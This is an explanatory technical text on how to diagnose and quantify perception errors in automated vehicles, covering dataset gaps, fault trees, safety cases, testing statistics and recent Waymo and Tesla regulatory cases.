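Wrong labels are hard to notice when the training and test data share them. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians and the labellers skipped 300. The detector learned from data with the same gaps, so it finds 630 of the 700 labelled pedestrians but only 60 of the 300 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is 10 per cent, while the true rate is 31 per cent. The evaluation also counts those 60 correct detections as false ones. To find such gaps, the team should have people relabel a sample without seeing the existing boxes.

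Labelling mistakes have their own causes. If unclear instructions led to an omission, correcting 300 boxes won't prevent the same omission in the next delivery. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) studies labelling mistakes across several companies in the automotive supply chain and traces their effects through the model to the system's final decisions.

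An inadequate dataset can also meet the requirements set for it. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is for at least 10,000 fully annotated images, which 10,000 images of an empty motorway would satisfy. Another requires the dataset to include pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. In the accompanying tests, a pedestrian who is 70.1 per cent hidden fails. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, although a detector trained on it could easily miss people partly hidden behind parked cars. A better requirement would set a minimum number of pedestrians for each range of occlusion.

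In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues look for dataset gaps by comparing the model's performance on recorded data with the targets in the system requirements. They also point out that a team can't cover every scenario without investigating specific hazards.

The history of a dataset often suggests where to look for the cause of an error. Hawkins's stop-sign detector is meant for British roads, but its images come from Germany and from a different camera. The team removed signs that don't exist in Britain and checked that the two cameras were comparable. It also combined the rare wildlife warning signs into a single class, which made the class sizes more equal but added no new images. To make up for a shortage of heavy rain, it used synthetic images. If the detector later misses signs in heavy rain, those images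 are an obvious possible cause. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that synthetic data reduce the risk of wrong labels but may not match real conditions closely enough.

The team also has to check that the test data are independent of the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that nuScenes and Argoverse 2 include the same places in their training and test sets, and that online mapping methods score much lower when the two sets cover separate locations. If a detector was trained on data from a street, a good result there doesn't rule out missing training data as the cause of its errors elsewhere.

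### Retraining with and without the suspected data

The most direct way to test a suspected gap in the data is to fill it and train again. A single comparison isn't enough, because two networks trained on identical data can differ when training starts from different random weights. In this invented experiment, a team trains five networks on each of three datasets and measures how many low-sun cars they miss:

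| Training data | Miss rates in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 22, 19, 24, 21% | 21.2% |
| Original plus 2,000 random images | 19, 21, 18, 22, 20% | 20.0% |
| Original plus 2,000 low-sun images | 13, 11, 15, 12, 14% | 13.0% |

The random images show how much the detector gains from more data alone. Compared with them, the low-sun images reduce the miss rate by 7 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4.7 to 9.3), so the shortage of low-sun images is one cause of the misses. The detector still misses 13 per cent, so the team has to look for other causes. If another 2,000 low-sun images lower the rate only to 12 per cent, the camera or the network is a more likely cause of the remaining misses than the amount of data.

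The interval covers only the variation between training runs. If the test images all come from one road on two winter mornings, the improvement may not carry over to other roads.

Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training image contributed to a particular output. The exact method is to remove one image, retrain, and repeat this for every image. For a dataset of 52,000 images, like the one in Hawkins's example, that would take 59 years on one machine if each training run took ten hours. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a dataset of n images, removing image i changes the loss (the error measure used in training) on a test image by approximately

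(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here g_test and gᵢ describe how the loss on each of the two images changes when the network's weights change slightly, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The estimate assumes that removing the training image barely changes the trained network. This is only roughly true of deep networks, and H is far too large to calculate exactly, so the ranking is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

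To test an attribution method, the team can remove the 500 images it ranks as most helpful for detecting low-sun cars, retrain the detector several times, and compare the miss rate with that after removing 500 random low-sun images. If both removals raise the miss rate by the same amount, the ranking adds no useful information. Attribution can help find mislabelled images that train the detector to ignore a car, but it can't identify missing data because it ranks only images in the dataset.

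### Several causes at once

Two conditions can be much more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of stopped cars in normal conditions, 4 per cent in low sun, 5 per cent through a dirty windscreen and 30 per cent with both. Cleaning the windscreen would lower the miss rate by 26 percentage points, and shading the camera from the sun would lower it by 25. These reductions add up to 51 points, but the two conditions together raised the miss rate by only 28, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The team should test the suspected conditions both separately and together, then choose the most practical repair.

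A recall filing can leave the cause of an error unclear. The description of Waymo's construction-zone recall links two possible causes with "and/or", so a reader can't tell whether fixing only one would be enough.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in poor visibility also involves several possible causes. FSD relies on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

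NHTSA has linked nine incidents to the problem and is examining six more, Just Auto reports. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to the findings quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

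Tesla says drivers must remain attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a further request for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the vehicles have a defect.

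In Burton's terms, the detector's miss and the late warning are separate links in the chain. Glare or fog may cause both, because the perception software and the degradation detection depend on the same cameras. The driver is a further safeguard but needs time to respond. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond at 30 m/s and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car travels 150 m before it stops. The warning would have to come at least 5 seconds before the car would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle, so a warning one second before impact would be too late even for a fully attentive driver.

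After the fatal crash, Tesla updated the degradation detection. By its own analysis, the update would have affected three of the nine crashes. This counterfactual test of one suspected cause suggests that the weakness the update addressed can't explain the other six. The update might not have prevented even those three, since an earlier warning might still have come too late. The result also doesn't show that the update would help in a third of all such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

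Jalopnik suggests that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. This is plausible because fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Radar also has trouble with stationary objects, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2021 that it had become a source of noise compared with the cameras. A fair test would recreate the crashes with and without radar and keep the rest of the software as similar as possible. It would also need to include an improved warning without radar, since either change alone might prevent some of the crashes, and neither might prevent others.

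### When "not enough data" is not a cause

Many investigations conclude that the training data contained too few examples. This is often true, but it rarely explains why a specific error occurred, because more data would improve almost any detector. The team should ask why the examples were missing. UL Solutions gives the example of a dataset that lacked a certain kind of animal because its specification was incomplete. If the team adds pictures of that animal but doesn't correct the specification, the next dataset may lack a different animal.

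In the low-sun case, suppose the software that selects training images rejects any frame in which more than 30 per cent of the pixels are saturated. The engineers wrote this rule to remove faulty exposures, but it also removes most images with the sun behind a vehicle. If the team records more low-sun scenes, the software will reject those too. The root cause is the selection rule, and changing it may cost less than a day of recording.

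Because this explanation is specific, the team can also check its predictions. If the selection rule caused the error, the rejected frames should contain many stopped cars, and the detector should also perform poorly at tunnel exits, where bright daylight saturates the camera in a similar way. If the rejected frames contain hardly any vehicles, the team should keep looking for the cause, even if retraining on new images reduces the error.

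## Estimating how often an error leads to harm

Once a team knows what causes an error, it can estimate how often the error will hurt someone. It multiplies three factors:

harm per hour = situations per hour × probability of a dangerous error in such a situation × probability that nothing else prevents the harm.

Suppose a car encounters a stopped car in low sun once every 50 hours of driving. In one of every 1,000 such encounters, its detector misses the stopped car for so long that it would cause a collision, but a second sensor triggers the brakes in nine of ten such cases. The car would then have 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, or one every 500,000 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one every 12 or 13 days.

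The second factor has to describe a whole error pattern, such as 19 misses in 150 frames. The team can estimate the third factor by injecting the pattern into simulated drives and counting the crashes, using importance sampling if crashes are rare.

### Fault trees

A fault tree breaks such probabilities down further. It starts from a dangerous event and works back through gates. At an OR gate, any one input is enough, so small probabilities roughly add up. At an AND gate, all the inputs must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Suppose a car has separate camera and lidar channels, and either can trigger the brakes. A tree for "the car does not brake for a stopped car" could have these branches, joined by an OR gate:

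| Branch | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| Camera channel and lidar channel both fail | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Planner ignores a correctly detected car | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Brake computer fails | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

An event tree works in the other direction, from an error to its possible outcomes. Patel and colleagues list a method that combines both kinds of tree to analyze functional insufficiencies.

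Engineers traditionally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. A trained network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn part does. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) nevertheless treats a learned component's failure as a basic event, the lowest level of a fault tree, because the images vary even if the network doesn't. The failure probability is the share of inputs the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. It depends on the surroundings as well as the network, so the same detector can fail more or less often in another city.

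### Faults and insufficiencies in one tree

Component fault trees give each component its own small fault tree and connect the trees in the same way that the components are connected. Marc Zeller of Siemens extended them to component fault and deficiency trees. A "deficiency" combines a functional insufficiency, such as a detector's poor performance in glare, with the condition that triggers it, such as the sun behind a stopped car.

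The patent *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024) describes the basic fault tree. An OR gate combines a component's hardware failure and its deficiency. An AND gate then lets the resulting error through only if a mitigation also fails. If the hardware fails in one encounter in a million, the deficiency appears in one in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors, then errors get through in (0.001 + 0.000001) × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁴ of encounters. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the detector, it may catch far fewer than 90 per cent of the errors caused by glare.

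Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* presents a case study of a small rover with ultrasonic sensors and a camera-based pedestrian detector. The study used fault trees without probabilities to find cut sets, combinations of faults and deficiencies that are enough to cause a collision or an unintended stop. If a cut set has only one entry, that fault or deficiency can cause the hazard on its own.

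The patent lets analysts assign a probability to each deficiency, but Zeller lists the lack of a method for obtaining these probabilities as an open point. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks and says it is sometimes better to model the insufficiency and its triggering condition separately. Doing so would also make the probabilities easier to estimate. For example, analysts could use driving records to estimate how often the sun is low, and tests to estimate how often the detector fails when it is.

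### Failures with a shared cause

The least reliable entry in the table above is the probability that both channels fail, calculated as a product. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as strong light that blinds the camera and lidar. This shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, while the remaining failures coincide in (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Both channels therefore fail about once in 10,000 encounters instead of once in a million, and the total for the tree becomes about 33 times as high. Halving the unshared failures would then reduce the total by less than 1 per cent.

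In Werling and colleagues' motorway example, three sensors that fail independently could each miss about one obstacle in 2,450 and the system would still meet its limit on failures to react. If a tenth of those misses affected all three sensors at once, the system would fail to react about 80 times as often as the limit allows.

VDA (2025), a handbook from the German car industry's association, lists common cause analysis as a separate method alongside fault trees. For learned components, the analyst should check whether the channels share training images, labelling instructions, software libraries or weather conditions. The team should also run both channels on the same encounters to measure how often they fail together. If each channel fails once in 1,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both would fail together an average of 0.03 times in 30,000 encounters. If a tenth of the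 failures are shared, this would happen about three times.

### Bayesian networks for triggering conditions

Two channels can also fail together when no single event disables both. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters take place in fog. Each channel fails in 5 per cent of those and in 0.05 per cent of the others, so each still fails about once in 1,000 encounters overall. Even if the channels are independent within each kind of weather, the probability that both fail is

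0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 25 times the product of the overall rates.

A Bayesian network handles this by giving each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. It also gives the probability of a cause once an effect has been observed. The probability that there was fog is about 50 per cent after a single channel fails and 99 per cent after a joint failure.

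Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built such a network at Bosch for a lidar detector. Two experts chose the variables and drew the arrows between them. In their network, weather affects the road surface and the light, which both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and objects being cut off at the edge of view all affect misses. The researchers filled in the tables separately for each cell of a grid around the car, by counting outcomes in about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. They found more misses far from the car and for largely hidden objects.

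The grid has about 140 cells of 20 by 10 m, each containing an average of roughly 140 instances, which the tables divide further by condition. These small samples probably explain why some cells show no misses while their neighbours show many. The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72 to 76 per cent, depending on the condition it used. This is hard to interpret without the overall miss rate, because if the detector missed a quarter of all objects, always predicting a detection would be right 75 per cent of the time. Adee and colleagues also warn that the entries for rare states, such as tunnel lighting, are unreliable, and that test data from the same places as the training data can exaggerate the accuracy.

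The experts may also leave a condition out of the network. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding such gaps. The method picks out scenes with unusually many outcomes that are improbable according to the network. Experts inspect these scenes for a possible cause, such as cars loaded on a trailer, then add it to the network and check whether the number of unexplained scenes falls. The method can find only conditions that appear in the recordings.

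### A safety case for perception

Salay and colleagues turned the three-factor calculation into a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. ISCaP links a limit on the whole car's crashes to miss rates that testers can measure on single frames.

Their example is the PointPillars lidar detector, for which the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames (nine until the tracker drops the stopped car, and five more that lead to a crash). The calculation combines these upper limits:

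| Factor | Upper limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in an ordinary scene | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | At most 6.7% of frames missed |
| Pattern in a crowded scene | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | At most 11% of frames missed |
| Pattern in any approach | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 4.3% of scenes crowded |
| Crash if the pattern occurs | 1 | Cautious assumption |
| Approaches per 0.1 s of driving | 0.0022 | A stopped car every 500 m |

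The product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 such intervals, so the limit is 0.008 crashes per hour, or about one every 126 hours. The real rate could be much lower, partly because some patterns with 14 misses are harmless. For example, two separate groups of nine never interrupt the braking. The rate could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues suggest a different formula for conditions in which misses persist, such as a car surface that reflects lidar poorly.

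ISCaP also reserves part of the permitted risk for scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this reserve on an American list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of light vehicles. But the remaining 0.6 per cent comes from crashes by human drivers, and automated cars may crash in situations that people handle easily.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reused the template for a camera-based detector, but entered the 23 per cent miss rate for single frames where ISCaP requires the probability of the whole pattern. Its limit of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per tenth of a second amounts to 18 crashes an hour. Even this isn't a cautious estimate, because if each frame had an independent 23 per cent chance of a miss, about 40 per cent of 55-frame approaches would contain the dangerous pattern. Converting every result to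 crashes per hour makes such mistakes easier to notice.

### How many encounters a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each encounter, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n encounters without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if the system fails once.

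It is tempting to assume that two channels fail independently because the assumption reduces the testing needed. A team can show with 3,000 encounters that each channel fails at most once in 1,000. If the channels fail independently, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million, which would take 3 million encounters to show directly.

The encounters must also be independent. If they come in groups of ten from the same street and weather, and each group passes or fails together, 30,000 encounters count as only 3,000, and the team has shown a rate of one in 1,000.

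### From a safety target to a miss rate: an aircraft example

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a permitted failure rate to a requirement on a neural network. The example is an aircraft, not a car. While the aircraft taxis, a camera-based system warns the crew of "No Entry" signs. The derivation has four steps:

1. The warning may malfunction 10⁻³ times per flight hour. This is a lenient target, because the consequences are minor and the pilots remain the main safeguard.
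2. A fault tree and assumptions about flight length and the number of signs reduce this to a permitted probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missing a sign.
3. The network has 12 images in which to find the sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six contain a detection.
4. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 12.4 per cent per image just meets the target. Pai requires at most 10 per cent, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

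Pai also calculates that a team needs 26,393 independent samples to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. The formula works for any distribution of the data, so it may require more samples than other methods.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, and therefore uses the formula only to set requirements and says that a team cannot use it to verify them. As with the stop signs, a network that misses one sign in ten in every image of it meets the 10 per cent requirement but misses signs 500 times as often as the limit allows. The team must also test the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit directly, which takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

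The method could be used for cars, but it would need different numbers, because a driverless car has no pilot as a safeguard when it misses a pedestrian, and the consequences are not minor.

### Perception and planning errors together

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models failures of perception and of the "driving policy", meaning the planner and its safety monitors. The simulated car has eight possible states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not. Recordings of human driving determine how often it changes state. Accidents can happen only while the car should be braking, and they count as serious above 15 m/s and minor below it.

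The next table gives accident probabilities over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving.

| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; perfect policy | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perfect perception; policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Just over 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000; policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, doubled after late detection | 1.8% | 3% |
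| The same, with a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

The last two rows also include accidents that happen before the car detects a hazard it had overlooked. When Popov and colleagues excluded these accidents, varying the share of hazards overlooked between one in a million and one in 10,000 barely changed the result. They conclude that the result depends mainly on the reliability of the driving policy.

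That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The researchers note that the failure figures for perception and policy have different units, so equal numbers don't mean equal quality. In the first row, the car is also assumed to detect every overlooked hazard after a short delay, during which no accident can happen. That delay averages 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections, but in the low-sun example an extra half second was enough to cause a collision. The model's transition rates suggest well over 100 hazards an hour. Even at 100, perception would overlook about 900 in 9,100 hours, yet the total accident probability is only 0.22 per cent. That means roughly one overlooked hazard in 400,000 leads to an accident, while ISCaP assumes that every dangerous pattern does.

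Popov and colleagues consider the car less safe than human drivers. At 60 km/h, a 1.2 per cent probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours is equivalent to one in about 45 million km. This is higher than the human death rate they quote (one in hundreds of millions of kilometres) but lower than the human injury rate (one in several million). Whether the car is less safe therefore depends on how many of the "serious" accidents would be fatal.

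### The dispute over quantification

Whether such figures mean anything for learned components is disputed. One objection is that traffic and driving habits change, and a retrained detector makes different errors. Another is that test data are rarely independent. The most serious is that unknown triggering conditions are missing from the tree and so count as impossible. If the tree gives one collision in a million encounters and an unlisted condition causes one more in every 100,000, the true rate is 11 times the estimate.

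Releasing a car means accepting some risk, even if nobody has calculated it, and a team without a target can't decide whether a 5 per cent miss rate is acceptable. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) therefore argues for quantitative claims that connect the safety of the whole system to test evidence for the learned component. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of the average human driver in Germany at about 10⁻⁵ per hour and expect that automated cars will have to do better.

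Estimating a separate rate for each condition partly addresses the objection about change. In the fog example, if the share of encounters in fog rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the joint failure rate roughly triples, and the team can calculate the new rate without more tests. In ISCaP, a retrained detector requires new frame-level miss rates, but the structure of the argument stays the same. Neither approach helps if a new kind of vehicle changes the miss rate within a condition.

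The team can at least estimate how often new conditions still appear. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard one in statistics, is the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. If six conditions each appeared once in 30,000 independent encounters, the chance that the next encounter contains a new one is about one in 5,000. This estimate applies only to the same roads and to conditions that someone would recognise.

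Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier evidence, such as a sound design process, and assumes the least favourable case consistent with that evidence. Suppose a team is 90 per cent confident before testing that its system fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, and wants to show a rate of at most one in 10,000. The least favourable case assigns the remaining 10 per cent probability to a failure rate just above one in 10,000. About 8,300 encounters without a failure then raise the team's confidence that it has met the target to 95 per cent, instead of the usual 30,000. If the initial confidence is only 50 per cent, the team needs almost 33,000. The method saves testing only if the earlier evidence is strong, and the team has to judge whether that evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence.

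Popov and colleagues also concede that once a fleet has recorded enough accidents to estimate its accident rate precisely, their model would give a less certain answer from the same data. They consider the model most useful early in design, when a team has to divide the permitted risk between components and find out which assumptions matter most. They cite work on expanding a fleet gradually, so that a mistaken estimate affects few cars at first.

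In practice, the most defensible argument uses measured rates to support claims about the listed conditions, and cut sets, the search for shared causes and expert review to support the claim that the list is adequate. A team should give the final figure as a range and state the assumptions that affect it most. In the two-channel example, the probability of a joint failure ranges from one in a million if the channels fail independently to one in 10,000 if they share a tenth of their failures.

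## Changing the design and checking that the change worked

If the estimated risk is too high, the team has to change the design, then show that the change removed the danger without creating another. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its freeway-capable cars because some had driven into construction zones, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier fix stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

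### Matching the measure to the cause

| Cause | Measure | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves something out | Rewrite the requirement | Other components may no longer meet theirs |
| Too few examples, or wrong labels | Add or relabel data and retrain | New errors elsewhere |
| Training gives rare misses too little weight | Change the training objective | More phantoms |
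| The sensor cannot capture the object | Add a sensor or channel that works differently | Conflicting reports, more hardware to fail |
| The team can recognise the error but not prevent it | Add a run-time monitor | False alarms |
| No repair exists yet | Narrow the operational design domain | Driving moves to other roads or times |

A new requirement can reduce the danger even if no component improves. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a collision on 23 January near an elementary school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

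If Waymo's figures are right, the detector and the brakes did well, but the car's speed before the child appeared still mattered. Braking reduced the square of the speed by about 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that braked equally hard over the same distance from √253 ≈ 16 mph would have stopped just short of the child. The figures are rounded and the child was moving, so driving 1 mph slower might not have prevented the collision. But lowering the car's speed limit past parked vehicles at school pick-up time would help, and it requires changing only the planner. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

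Changing the training objective usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose a team doubles the weight on missed pedestrians in training. Misses fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 pedestrians, but phantoms rise from two to six an hour. Whether this is an improvement depends on how hard the planner brakes for the phantoms.

More training cannot remove a cause such as glare. An independent sensor can help, but failures it shares with the first sensor limit the benefit.

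Narrowing the operational design domain is often the fastest measure. After the April flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits. NHTSA recorded this as only an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the permanent one. A team that narrows the domain should likewise keep its analysis open, or it may later lift the restriction without having found the cause.

### New errors from retraining

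In the low-sun experiment, extra images reduced the miss rate, but the test covered only cars in low sun. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the new version may miss objects that the old one found. Researchers call these new mistakes negative flips.

Suppose the old detector fails in 500 of 20,000 test encounters and the retrained one in 420. Comparing the results encounter by encounter shows that retraining corrected 200 failures and introduced 120. Among 300 cyclists at dusk, it corrected two and introduced 14. If retraining had no real effect on this group, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a result at least this bad would occur about once in 480 times. The retrained detector has fewer failures overall, but it is probably worse at finding cyclists at dusk. A team that compares many groups also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

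Even updates that aim to preserve a network's decisions can introduce mistakes, as Rane's 8-bit conversions did.

To limit such losses, the team can train several networks on the new data and choose the one with the fewest dangerous new misses. It must then test that network on data not used to choose it, because the low number of misses may be partly due to chance. The team can also give the dusk cyclists more weight in training, though this may cause new misses in another group.

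### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the software's output while the car drives. If something looks wrong, it triggers a response, such as slowing down.

Published results for perception monitors are modest. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the *TRIM* monitor ranked the two correctly about 69 per cent of the time. If its scores for both kinds of frame follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of frames without a miss would catch only about 17 per cent of frames with one. With misses in 15 per cent of frames, as in the *TRIM* data, the monitor would catch about 26 of the 150 frames with a miss in every 1,000 frames and raise about 43 false alarms.

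At ten frames a second, that is 43 false alarms in 100 seconds, far too many for a monitor that triggers hard braking. The alarms could still be used to make the car keep a slightly larger distance. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce the false ones, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 m during a one-second wait.

Strong responses have stronger side effects, such as the rear-end collisions that followed when researchers added emergency braking to a learned driving model.

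A team can estimate when a design change's side effects outweigh its benefit. Suppose a monitor prevents eight collisions in 10,000 encounters and brakes needlessly in 200 of them. If more than 1 in 25 of the needless brakings cause an equally serious collision, the monitor does more harm than good.

### Testing before release

Four tests check a change before release, here for a car that has driven between cones into a closed lane:

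1. Repeat the original case. If the new software passes all 20 simulated runs, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most 14 per cent of such runs.
2. Vary the case. Change the spacing of the cones, the light, the car's speed and the hazard in its own lane, and look for the point at which the car enters the closed lane again.
3. Rerun all earlier cases, including those with other causes. Check the size of the safety margins as well as passes and failures, because a change can reduce a comfortable margin to a few centimetres.
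4. Test on fresh data that the developers have not seen. A separate group should keep these data and record each use.

Fresh data lose their value with repeated use. If a team tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and tests each on the same data at the 5 per cent significance level, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look better, depending on how similar the versions are. After a few rounds of testing, the team needs new recordings.

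The team then adds the error and its variations to the error list and corrects the requirements. For the closed lane, a new requirement could be: "The car shall not cross a line of cones unless police or road workers direct it to, or staying in its lane would cause a collision." Developers can then see which danger takes priority, and testers can check whether the car meets the requirement.

### Closed freeway lanes

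According to Waymo's June filing with NHTSA, the first six entries into construction zones were in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. The zones had been scheduled in advance, but the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

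The June filing for this recall, 26E035, promised only unspecified software improvements and operating procedures. The amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July has a measure for each of the two possible causes, failed recognition and wrong priorities, and others for cars that enter a zone anyway:

| Problem | Measure |
|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the zone | Better recognition software; operational changes that better identify planned construction zones |
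| The car gives priority to avoiding other hazards | More appropriate priority for construction zones |
| The car is already in the zone | Lower speed; better response to emergency vehicles; more remote assistance |

This combination is sensible because identifying planned zones in advance can help even when the car misses a sign. But advance information cannot cover closures that road workers set up at short notice. The car also slows down only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so one recognition error could defeat both the first and the last safeguard.

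Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The filing does not include test results or the number of closed lanes the cars had handled correctly, so an outsider cannot calculate a failure rate before or after the change.

The entries resumed in autumn. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, after Waymo introduced new restrictions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two of the events behind California's response. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

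On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo attributes the entries to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". But the California regulator sees a recurring problem that earlier corrections had not solved. The published accounts don't establish whether the autumn entries had the same causes as those in spring. If they did, Waymo's repair was inadequate and its tests were probably too narrow. If the causes were new, the repair may have worked as intended, but the list of triggering conditions was incomplete. The June recall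 covered only fifth-generation cars, while the November recall also includes the sixth generation, so the team would have to check each generation separately.

The reported autumn count starts on 1 October. If no entries occurred in the 14 weeks after freeway service resumed, the fix may have seemed successful. In spring, entries occurred on three dates within 38 days. Counting dates is better than counting cars because cars that pass the same cones on the same night are not independent evidence. If the fix did nothing and entries continued at the spring rate, 14 weeks without one would occur only about once in 2,300 times. But three dates are a very small sample, and at the lowest rate compatible with them at 95 per cent confidence, the chance is about one in eight. The cars may also have encountered fewer closures in summer.

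To defend its safety, Waymo reports that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. If these figures are right, they are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on average. But the cars enter closed lanes so rarely that even a high risk per entry would barely change the average, so the figures are poor evidence about safety in closed lanes.

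The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn entries also does not establish that such entries are safe. If each entry had a 20 per cent chance of injuring someone, 11 in a row would still pass without an injury about one time in 12. California is therefore right to ask for specific evidence before it reopens the freeways. Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

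Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further entries in the meantime, but some journeys will move to city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. A team that narrows the operational design domain should estimate this added risk.

### School buses

In the school-bus case, an update to one component exposed a weakness in another. Waymo's cars have a feature that makes them move on when they might be blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused the problem only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

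A test of the prediction component alone might have shown an improvement. To find the new error, engineers needed to run the whole stack through encounters with stopped school buses, long enough for the software to compute whether the car should move again.

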